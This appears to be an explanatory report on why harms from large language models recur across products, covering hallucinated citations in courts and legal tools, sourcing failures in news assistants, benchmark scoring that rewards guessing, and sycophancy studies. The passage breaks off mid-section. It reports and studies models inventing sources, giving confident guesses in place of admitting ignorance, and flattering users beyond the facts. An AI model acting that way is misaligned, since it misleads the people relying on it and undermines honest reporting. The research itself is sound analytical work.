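# Why harms from large language models recur across many applications, and what drives their spread

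## What counts as a harm, and how many products come to rest on few models

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. This ability lets it answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write computer code. Companies have built such models into chatbots, search engines, office software and specialist tools for medicine and law. Researchers were listing the harms these products could cause before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, the same kinds of harm have recurred in products that otherwise have little in common.

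Language models sometimes present an untrue claim or a non-existent source as fact, which researchers call hallucination. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of who answers for harm from language models, cites evaluations that found fabricated references in evidence reviews and invented precedents in legal work. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) cites audits of oncology and other clinical uses that found appreciable rates of error or hallucination.

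A tool for reviewing evidence, a legal research assistant and a clinical chatbot serve different customers and draw on different documents. They may still run on the same underlying model, in which case a single repair could reach all three. They may instead share only a training method that every developer uses. The common factor might also be outside the software, if busy professionals readily trust fluent prose. Or the three may share nothing important, and a popular technology may just be failing in many places at once.

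### Flaws, incidents and harms

Harm here means damage to a person, group or institution that a language model's output or action helped cause. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines harm as an adverse experience people have because a system is operating in the world. By either definition, a model that produces a falsehood in a laboratory test has a flaw but has not yet harmed anyone.

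Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for cases that support an argument. The model's tendency to invent cases is a flaw, and it exists whether or not anyone asks. If the lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, the filing is an incident, an event that somebody can record and date. The harm is the resulting damage, such as the client losing the argument or the court having to spend a day looking for a judgment that does not exist. A colleague who checks the citations before filing prevents the harm, but the flaw is still there for the next user. Harm can also occur without any flaw, as when a model does what its user asks and writes a convincing fraudulent email.

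The harm a flaw does depends heavily on the setting. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) gives the example of false output, which may carry a high risk when a user asks for political information and a low one when the user is writing fiction. Harm totals also depend on the record-keeper's choices, so two careful record-keepers can reach different totals from the same events. In a summary of the CSET AI Harm Framework, a scheme for tracking harms, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute advises record-keepers to decide first which types of harm to monitor and what to count as AI.

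### How a language-model product is made

The work begins with pretraining. A developer gathers text on a huge scale, much of it from the public internet, and trains a model to predict missing or following words. The text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label it by hand: hide a word in "I like ___ sprouts" and the original sentence contains the solution. In mathematical terms the model learns a probability for any sequence of words (strictly, of tokens, which are words or parts of words), one step at a time:

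P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. To write, the program draws a word from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The model is trained to match its training text, and the formula does not distinguish a true sentence from a false one that people often write. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) describes one consequence in GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. When the correct answer to a question was a rare place name, such as a town in Namibia, GPT-3 often answered with a common one, such as "America".

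Developers next train the model on human preferences. People mark the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Chen and colleagues trace the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to OpenAI's InstructGPT. Among later variants, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces many of the human labels with a written set of principles, and direct preference optimisation does without a separate model of what people like. All of these methods move the model towards answers that someone or something has judged to be good, which may not be correct.

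A foundation model is a model that a developer trains on broad data and that can then serve a wide range of tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University, and chose the word "foundation" to convey that such a model is unfinished. Somebody still has to fit it to a task, a step known as adaptation. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's past letters. The other is prompting, which is writing instructions for the model in ordinary language without changing its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). With GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, prompting alone became good enough for many tasks. Adaptation then took little work, and a new product could differ from its foundation model by no more than a page of instructions.

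Deployment makes the adapted model available to users. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an application usually either sends requests to the developer's servers through a programming interface or uses a copy of the model on a hosting service. Engineers add a search function, filters, a user interface and permissions around the model. Several organisations may be involved. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the provider of the model, the integrator that writes the surrounding software, the deployer that places the system in a workplace and sets the rules, and the overseers who check the system. Any of the first three can change the product after launch, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

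Use is the last stage, and most harm to users occurs there. The user decides what to ask, how much to believe the answer, and whether to act on it.

### Three ways to sort harms

Researchers have drawn up many lists of what can go wrong along this chain. Three of them show how much a list depends on how the harms are sorted.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, groups 21 risks by type into six areas: discrimination and toxic language; leaks of private or dangerous information; misinformation; malicious use; harms from conversation with a human-like system; and harms related to jobs, unequal access and the environment. The 2022 version renamed some areas and distinguished more clearly between risks that researchers had observed and those they anticipated. It covers raw language models and, apart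 from general conversational agents, leaves out risks that depend on a particular application. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many such lists, used it as a starting framework because it was among the most cited and covered areas common to other lists.

Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and frameworks about algorithms in general and sorted the harms into five groups by their effect on people and society. Representational harms demean or erase a social group. Allocative harms deny people money or opportunities. Quality-of-service harms arise when a product works worse for some people than for others, as when speech recognition fails on certain voices. Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, and the fifth group covers damage to social systems as a whole. The groups overlap, and about four in five of the articles described more than one type. Shelby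 and colleagues defend the approach on practical grounds, arguing that a list of technical failures helps an engineer look for faults but is often little help in anticipating who will suffer.

Chen and colleagues drew on 200 studies published between 2021 and mid-2025 to sort harms by lifecycle stage into five groups: harms before deployment, harms in direct output, misuse, societal and systemic harms, and harms in downstream applications, which are closer to the people a product serves. They place hallucination under direct output and high-stakes decisions under downstream applications.

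A biased ranking of job applicants shows what each method reveals.

| Taxonomy | Sorts harms by | Place of a biased ranking of job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Type of risk | Discrimination |
| Shelby and colleagues | Effect on people and society | Allocative harm (loss of opportunity) |
| Chen and colleagues | Stage of the lifecycle | Training data, direct output or downstream application, depending on where the bias entered or did its damage |

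Amazon once tried to build a program that ranked applicants by their CVs. Weidinger and colleagues recount that the program marked down CVs containing the word "women", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected that, but the program still favoured men because the company's hiring history did, and Amazon abandoned the project. A second employer might prompt a general-purpose model to rank CVs when the model has learned from web text to associate certain jobs with men. A third employer's recruiters might reject everyone below a cut-off score without opening their applications. All three cases could be classed as "discrimination" or "loss of opportunity", but Chen and colleagues' scheme at least distinguishes between a bias that came from the training data and a decision that an employer left to a score.

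Sorting harms by stage does not fully explain why they recur, though. Amazon's data and the web text both count as training data, but the bias in Amazon's records stayed at Amazon, while the bias in a general-purpose model could reach every employer that uses it. Two of the five headings, misuse and societal harm, are also not really stages. Chaturvedi and colleagues use the same five groups and call them interdependent rather than sequential. Weidinger and colleagues sorted risks by type, but they also gave each of their six areas a mechanism and separately discussed where risks originate, from the choice of training data to the choice of use.

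### The claim that defects pass downstream

The best-known account of why harms recur comes from the Stanford report by Bommasani and colleagues. They observed that by 2021 almost every leading system for processing language was adapted from one of a few foundation models, such as Google's BERT, and they called this homogenization. An improvement to a foundation model can help everything built on it, but every adapted model also inherits the foundation model's defects. They compared a foundation model to a manufactured part used in many cars or aeroplanes, where a fault in the part causes failures across whole industries.

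The report also applied the idea to people affected by decisions. If many banks or employers make decisions with adaptations of one model, an applicant whom the model misjudges may be refused by all of them, whereas separate human judges would have differed. Economists and computer scientists call the underlying condition algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that share components.

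Products rest on few models largely because training one is expensive. Bommasani and colleagues quote an estimate of over $4.6 million for training GPT-3 once, not counting research, hardware and running costs. Adapting an existing model takes far less data and money, so it makes sense for most companies to rent or download what a few have built. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, distinguishes three ways systems can become alike: new systems may be adjustments of a few models, the models may come from a few datasets, and a few organisations may do the training. Only the first requires two products to contain the same model.

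*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers and singled out foundation models' massive scale and the way they sit unseen inside other products. A single model may underlie many thousands of extensions, and a person harmed by one of them may not know which model was involved. The paper also notes that many of the harms it lists had occurred to some degree in earlier technologies. Amazon's hiring program, for example, acquired its bias from one company's records. Inheritance from a foundation model therefore cannot fully explain harms that predate such models.

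The summary of the Stanford claim states without qualification that adapted models inherit the defects. The detailed chapter is more guarded. It refers to models used "with minimal adaptation", allows that developers might train a defect out during adaptation, and calls for research on how uniform the resulting failures are. The guarded version is the better one to use, and later experiments on social bias tested it.

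The comparison with cars shows the direction in which a fault could spread, but it is a much weaker guide to finding or fixing one. A regulator can trace a brake failure in several makes of car to one supplier and order a recall. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), a project that maps which products depend on which models, noted that foundation models had no comparable regulator and no reliable channel for passing on news of a fault. A brake is also easier to diagnose, because an engineer can measure it against a standard. A model's bad answer emerges from billions of parameters and may appear under one phrasing of a question but not another.

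### Candidate causes

The same harm may appear in many products because they inherit it from a shared model, but there are other possible reasons. Each would require the products to have something different in common, so an investigator should expect to find different evidence for each.

| Candidate cause | What the products share | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training aims | A reward for likely text, or for answers that people prefer | Separately built models fail in the same way, though not necessarily on the same questions |
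| Shared architecture | A design that takes in instructions and other text as one sequence | The failure appears wherever a product feeds outside text to a model, whatever the training data |
| Inheritance from one model | The same foundation model, or a copy of it | Products on that model share particular errors that products on other models lack |
| Convergence between developers | Similar data and methods, with no common model | Separately built models make the same particular mistakes more often than chance and difficulty explain |
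| Product design and human reliance | Similar interfaces, commercial incentives or habits of trust | Products on the same model differ in how much harm they do |

Convergence is easy to confuse with inheritance. Bommasani and colleagues give an older example from image recognition. Researchers trained many separate models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the models often relied on the same false clue, treating green grass in the background as a sign of a cow. Each model could learn this clue from the photographs without inheriting it from another model. It is harder to say whether language models converge to the same extent, because companies add large amounts of private data to the public text they have in common.

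Applications can also inherit a flaw from shared code rather than from a shared model. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) describes this danger in the ready-made code that connects applications to models. If a model fails to return a judgment, such code may report a low risk score, and an application that relies on the score will then allow an unchecked operation. Every application that imports the code has the same flaw, even if each uses a different model. Applications that import the code as a library can also receive a correction through it, but developers who pasted an example into their own program may keep the faulty version permanently.

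Product design and human reliance tend to cause harm together. Weidinger and colleagues warned that people may overestimate a system that presents itself as human-like and use it unsafely. They also noted that a company can reinforce a stereotype merely by giving its assistant a female persona, as makers of voice assistants had done before. Because the persona is a product choice, another company can make the same choice with an entirely different model.

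The causes can also combine in a single event. A training objective may make a model likely to fabricate information, several products that share the model may repeat the same fabrication, and readers may not check it because the layout makes it look reliable. Finding one cause therefore does not rule out the others.

### Why recurrence alone proves little

Similar incidents in different products don't prove that the products share a component. If ten companies use models that have nothing in common, each model might still give a seriously false answer once in 10,000 replies. At 100,000 questions a day, each would give about ten such answers daily. The chance that any one of them gives none in a day is (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or roughly one in 22,000. All ten companies would therefore have similar incidents practically every day.

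Growth in use has the same effect. Chen and colleagues report that ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to 700 million by August 2025. If average use per person and the rate of failure stayed the same, there would be seven times as many failures without any change in the model.

Broad labels also make harms seem alike. "Misinformation" can cover a wrong drug dose, an invented court judgment and a town put in the wrong place, which may have quite different causes. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that studies of hallucination differed too much in their definitions, prompts and subject areas to support an overall estimate of how often it occurs.

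Whether two products fail on the same items tells us more than the fact that both fail. If two models each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, and their errors are independent, they should miss about ten questions in common. An overlap of 60 would need an explanation, but the explanation might be that some questions are hard for any model. This possibility complicates every attempt to measure convergence.

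People can also make the opposite mistake and fail to connect harms that share a source. One defect in a foundation model may lead a chatbot to insult someone and a hiring tool to deny someone an interview. Bommasani and colleagues noted that such problems can at first seem peculiar to one use, and that companies that adapted a model had no automatic way to report them to its developer. A common source might become visible only when someone compiled reports from several products.

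The firmest evidence of where a harm originates comes from changing one component while holding the others fixed. An investigator could run the same legal research tool on two different foundation models, then run one of those models in two different tools. If the invented court cases appear only with a particular model, inheritance from that model is the likelier explanation. If they appear with both models, possible causes include the tool itself and a weakness that both models acquired separately.

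## Invented sources and false statements in courts, legal tools and news answers

Courts are a good place to look for invented sources, because whether a cited case exists is a matter of fact that the other side has a reason to check. The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers, who had limited access to a database of federal cases, used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief in New York that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

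These details come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in 2025. Similar cases came before Mata. In April 2023 a Brazilian electoral court fined a lawyer over a submission he had written with ChatGPT, and in May an Australian appeal court found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities.

### What the court database counts

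Charlotin counts decisions by courts and tribunals, generally only those where the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, though he also includes some in which AI use remained an allegation. An entry may record a fine or only a warning. The list omits invented cases that nobody noticed.

The number of court decisions in the database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the database, reported 2,184 by 10 October 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 in late November.

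Most of the people responsible are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries as of October, Vaquill attributed 885 to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Courts usually don't find out which tool produced the error. In 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Only 117 entries name one. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Anthropic's Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT's lead may reflect how many people use it. Some users may not have chosen to consult a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting The Guardian, describes a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a made-up case. The newspaper understood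 that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

### Why the count rose, and why it may be falling

The number of recorded decisions depends on at least three quantities:

recorded decisions ≈ AI-assisted filings × share with an invented source left in × share of those that a court notices and writes about

The use of AI in legal work has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer trainees at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports Stanford research that found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil suits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases.

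The error rate in legal citations has fallen overall since 2023. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between 2023 and 2025. They checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. A citation failed if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference number. The failure rate fell from about 25% with the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. American decisions involving lawyers multiplied about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, when the models were still far more reliable than GPT-3.5 had been, so growth in use and in detection must account for much of that increase.

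Even when a low percentage of citations are invented, many documents can contain at least one. If a brief has ten citations and the errors are independent, a 1.23% rate gives a 12% chance of at least one invented case, and a 6.57% rate gives a 49% chance. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and cite less famous ones, which take longer to check. But they modelled their tasks on filings that had already got people into trouble, so the rates may not hold for ordinary legal work.

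Detection has changed too. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and has built a program that checks references. In one Kansas case, the court had not established whether a brief contained invented material, but Charlotin records that his program found at least two examples.

The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. The comparison by Liu and colleagues cannot test that explanation, because its newest model dates from November 2025. Some of the fall may also be due to delays in finding cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the November total includes 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin would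 then have found more than 230 of the older decisions after the end of that year, and he may still find more from recent months.

Charlotin himself does not regard invented citations as a major problem, because there are so few cases. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 American decisions with roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, or one in 41,000. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only errors that courts caught, so neither number measures how often AI-assisted briefs are wrong.

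Invented references in scientific papers can be counted directly, without relying on complaints. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. The number of non-existent references rose sharply once researchers began using language models widely, and a conservative estimate for 2025 is 146,932. Better detection by readers cannot explain the increase, but it reflects both growth in use and the models' error rate, which the count does not separate.

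### Legal tools that retrieve real documents

An obvious remedy is to stop the model from citing cases from memory. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program first searches a collection of real documents, then gives the model the user's question and the passages it found. Among legal publishers selling this method, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and Casetext said it had eliminated the problem.

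Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). The products included Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two tools from Thomson Reuters, one of them part of its Westlaw service. Although these tools retrieve documents, they still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that an earlier Stanford study found rates of 58% to 82% for general-purpose chatbots answering legal questions. Retrieval probably helps a lot, though comparing two separate studies does not measure the benefit exactly.

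Retrieval does not prevent all errors, because the search may return the wrong document and the model may misdescribe the right one. Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania filing in which the lawyer cited a real decision, Blackwell v. Eskin, for a rule about what a person suing for defamation must prove, but the decision contains no such rule. A reader who checks only that the case exists will miss this kind of error.

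LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are rivals with their own document collections, so a defect in one company's data cannot explain why both had the problem. They might have used the same foundation model, but the products are closed, so outsiders cannot easily check. The test results are getting old, since the journal accepted the article in March 2025. Still, in April 2026 a lawyer in a federal appeal admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the court warned that the risk of error remained even with tools from trusted providers.

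### News answers and Gemini's sourcing problem

News assistants also search for documents before they answer, and a large study compared competing products on the same questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put more than 3,000 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. These included 30 core questions that every broadcaster used. Journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant.

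Of the 2,709 answers to core questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. An answer could fail for leaving out context, so this figure is not a hallucination rate. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% had significant accuracy problems. A sourcing problem could mean that the cited page did not support the claim or that the assistant gave no source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini used a satirical radio segment as evidence and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

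| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Comparing the assistants helps separate weaknesses they share from those specific to one product. The three other assistants had sourcing problems in about 18% of answers on average. If Gemini had matched them, the overall figure would have been about 18% instead of 31%, and the share of answers with any significant issue would have been about 34% instead of 45%. Roughly a third of answers therefore had a significant issue whichever company made the assistant. Most of Gemini's sourcing failures need an explanation specific to Gemini. The cause could be its model, its search function or the way it displayed links, and the ratings do not show which.

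All the assistants did worse on stories whose facts were still changing. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and their own staff rated the answers. That might have raised the rate of problems found for every assistant, but it would not easily explain why one did so much worse than the rest. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37%.

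### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) attributes hallucination to two things that nearly all developers do. They train models to match a body of text, and they judge them by tests that reward guessing. This explanation does not require products to share a model, data or architecture.

The first part concerns pretraining. Suppose somebody hands you a pile of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen falsehoods, and asks you to sort them. A language model can do this job if it labels as true any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it sorts badly, it must also write falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

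error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the actual frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. If an obscure person's birthday never appears in that text, no pattern reveals it, so the error rate in sorting true dates from false ones is near one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is small too. The bound is then close to 1, so the model will almost always get the date wrong.

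When many facts appear only once in a model's training text, many others probably don't appear at all. Similarly, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Kalai and colleagues use this idea, which goes back to Alan Turing, to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text contains some, which makes the problem worse.

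When the researchers asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong answer. This is what one would expect from a shared training aim, which makes models fail on the same kind of question but does not make them give the same wrong answer. Identical wrong answers would need a further explanation.

Developers could still teach a model to admit ignorance after pretraining. According to the second part of the account, they have not fully done so because most tests reward guessing. These tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

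They propose that tests should state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point. At 0.75 it costs three (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three).

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a one in four chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. One model guesses and gets ten more right and 30 wrong, while the other responds "I don't know" to all 40.

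| Scoring rule | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70 | 60 |
| Threshold 0.5, penalty 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Threshold 0.75, penalty 3 | −20 | 60 |

Under the usual rule, a developer that wants to top the rankings should release the first model.

### Objections to the scoring explanation

Rare facts and bad scoring do not explain every falsehood. Kalai and colleagues accept this and list other causes, including models unsuited to a task and errors copied from the training text. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", although the answer is not obscure. DeepSeek's R1, which works through a problem in steps, counted the letters correctly. Better models can therefore remove some errors even if the scoring stays the same.

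Other researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable, which would make changing the tests futile. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid it by saying "I don't know" to everything else. Their own proof that models hallucinate applies to models fresh from pretraining, whose probabilities match the training text. A developer can later change those probabilities to reduce hallucination, but the model will then answer fewer questions.

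A harder objection is that tests may not be the main incentive for models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that tests reward guessing but adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. A model trained on their choices would learn to sound certain whatever the published tests measured. Companies may also want assistants that always answer. The four news assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first study, and a commercial wish to be helpful would explain that as well as test scores do. Because these other incentives also favor confident answers, reforming the tests might help less than the scoring example suggests. Kalai and colleagues support their claim about tests with an argument about incentives and a look at ten tests. An experiment that varied the scoring during training would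 be stronger evidence.

Models may also be unable to detect when they are guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Of the answers that did express doubt, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of those that did not. The models' wording scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If models have no better way to detect errors than their wording suggests, penalizing errors would make them withhold many correct answers.

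However, a model's wording may be a poor guide to its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's data on GPT-4, which show that before reinforcement learning, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched less well. This suggests that at least some models have useful information about their own uncertainty and that they learn in later training not to use it, much as the scoring account would predict. But the data cover only one model and one type of question, and writing a legal brief is a different task.

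Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a model will still score higher on most tests by guessing than by declining to answer. The legal research tools may have erred partly for this reason, but their published error rates do not distinguish guesses from misreadings.

### Why professionals file unchecked output

People without lawyers are the largest group in the count of invented citations, and many cannot easily check what they file. Liu and colleagues note that they often lack access to commercial legal databases and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

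Lawyers have a duty to check their filings, and their failure to do so is usually blamed on workload. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads, too little support, and reliance on colleagues who may have used AI themselves. In many of the cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, however, so their share of all court filings is needed to tell whether they are overrepresented.

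Trust in a familiar supplier can have the same effect. In January 2026, a lawyer in California cited a non-existent case in a filing after Bloomberg Law, a research service, had reported it. The court accepted that the mistake was inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions. The lawyers in Mata had made a different error by asking the tool that invented the cases to supply the text of the opinions. Outside law, Hale (2026) describes on the technology site TechRadar a report on AI from the consulting firm KPMG that contained many AI hallucinations.

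News readers have even less reason to check AI answers. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

Warnings and training do not always stop lawyers from filing false material. In LeTennier, a New York appeal, the papers contained 23 fake citations, many of which counsel filed after learning of the problem. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, he told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000 for the invented material. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees, yet he filed a document with quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. When he learned of the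 error, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

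## Flattery and excessive agreement across competing chatbots

The people who rate answers during training may prefer answers that agree with the user, as well as confident ones. Models may then learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of a user more than the facts warrant. An answer can be sycophantic without stating anything false. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", the chatbot contradicts the user's words but still takes the user's side.

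Cheng, Lee and colleagues call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They compared 11 models with human advisers, then ran three experiments to test how a chatbot's approval affects people.

### How 11 models compared with people

Four of the models were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other seven, which anyone can download, came from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers gave the models three kinds of material. The first was 3,027 general requests for advice, which people had also answered. The second was 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts whose writers were judged to be in the wrong. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially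 harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

Another language model judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Answers that took no clear side did not count:

endorsement rate = clear endorsements ÷ (clear endorsements + clear refusals to endorse)

On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and the gap on the general requests was 48%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The article's chart shows each model's difference from a human rate of 39% on the general requests, which suggests the 48% gap is in percentage points. The models would then have endorsed about 87% of the actions, compared with 58% if the gap were a relative increase.

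The affirm-or-not coding leaves out most of the answers. For the median model, the rate is calculated from only 885 of the 3,027 requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. A chatbot that usually hedged and occasionally affirmed could therefore have a high rate. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. The forum's readers also have their own norms, though Cheng and colleagues report that the result held when they used paid raters' judgments instead.

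Even with these limits, models from seven developers sided with users far more readily than people did. The models are not all built on the same foundation model, so inheritance from a single one cannot explain this tendency.

### What approval did to users

The three experiments involved 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts, in which readers had faulted the writer but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's behaviour. One experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either took their side or did not.

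| Experiment | Belief in being right, after approval | Willingness to repair the conflict, after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repair meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. A warm tone did not significantly change these judgments. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

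They also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the same adviser again.

All the participants were English speakers in the United States, with a mean age of 38, and people elsewhere may expect different things from advice. Most of the outcomes were intentions that participants stated after one exchange. The study compared approval with criticism and left out neutral replies because people tended to read them as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that such a comparison does not show how people would have decided without AI. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite.

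### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Training on human preferences is the usual explanation for sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out how it could work. Raters choose the more agreeable of two answers slightly more often, perhaps because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. The standard formula links scores to choices:

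P(raters prefer the agreeing answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap)

where the gap is the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's score. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its starting point. In an idealised version of this step,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores.

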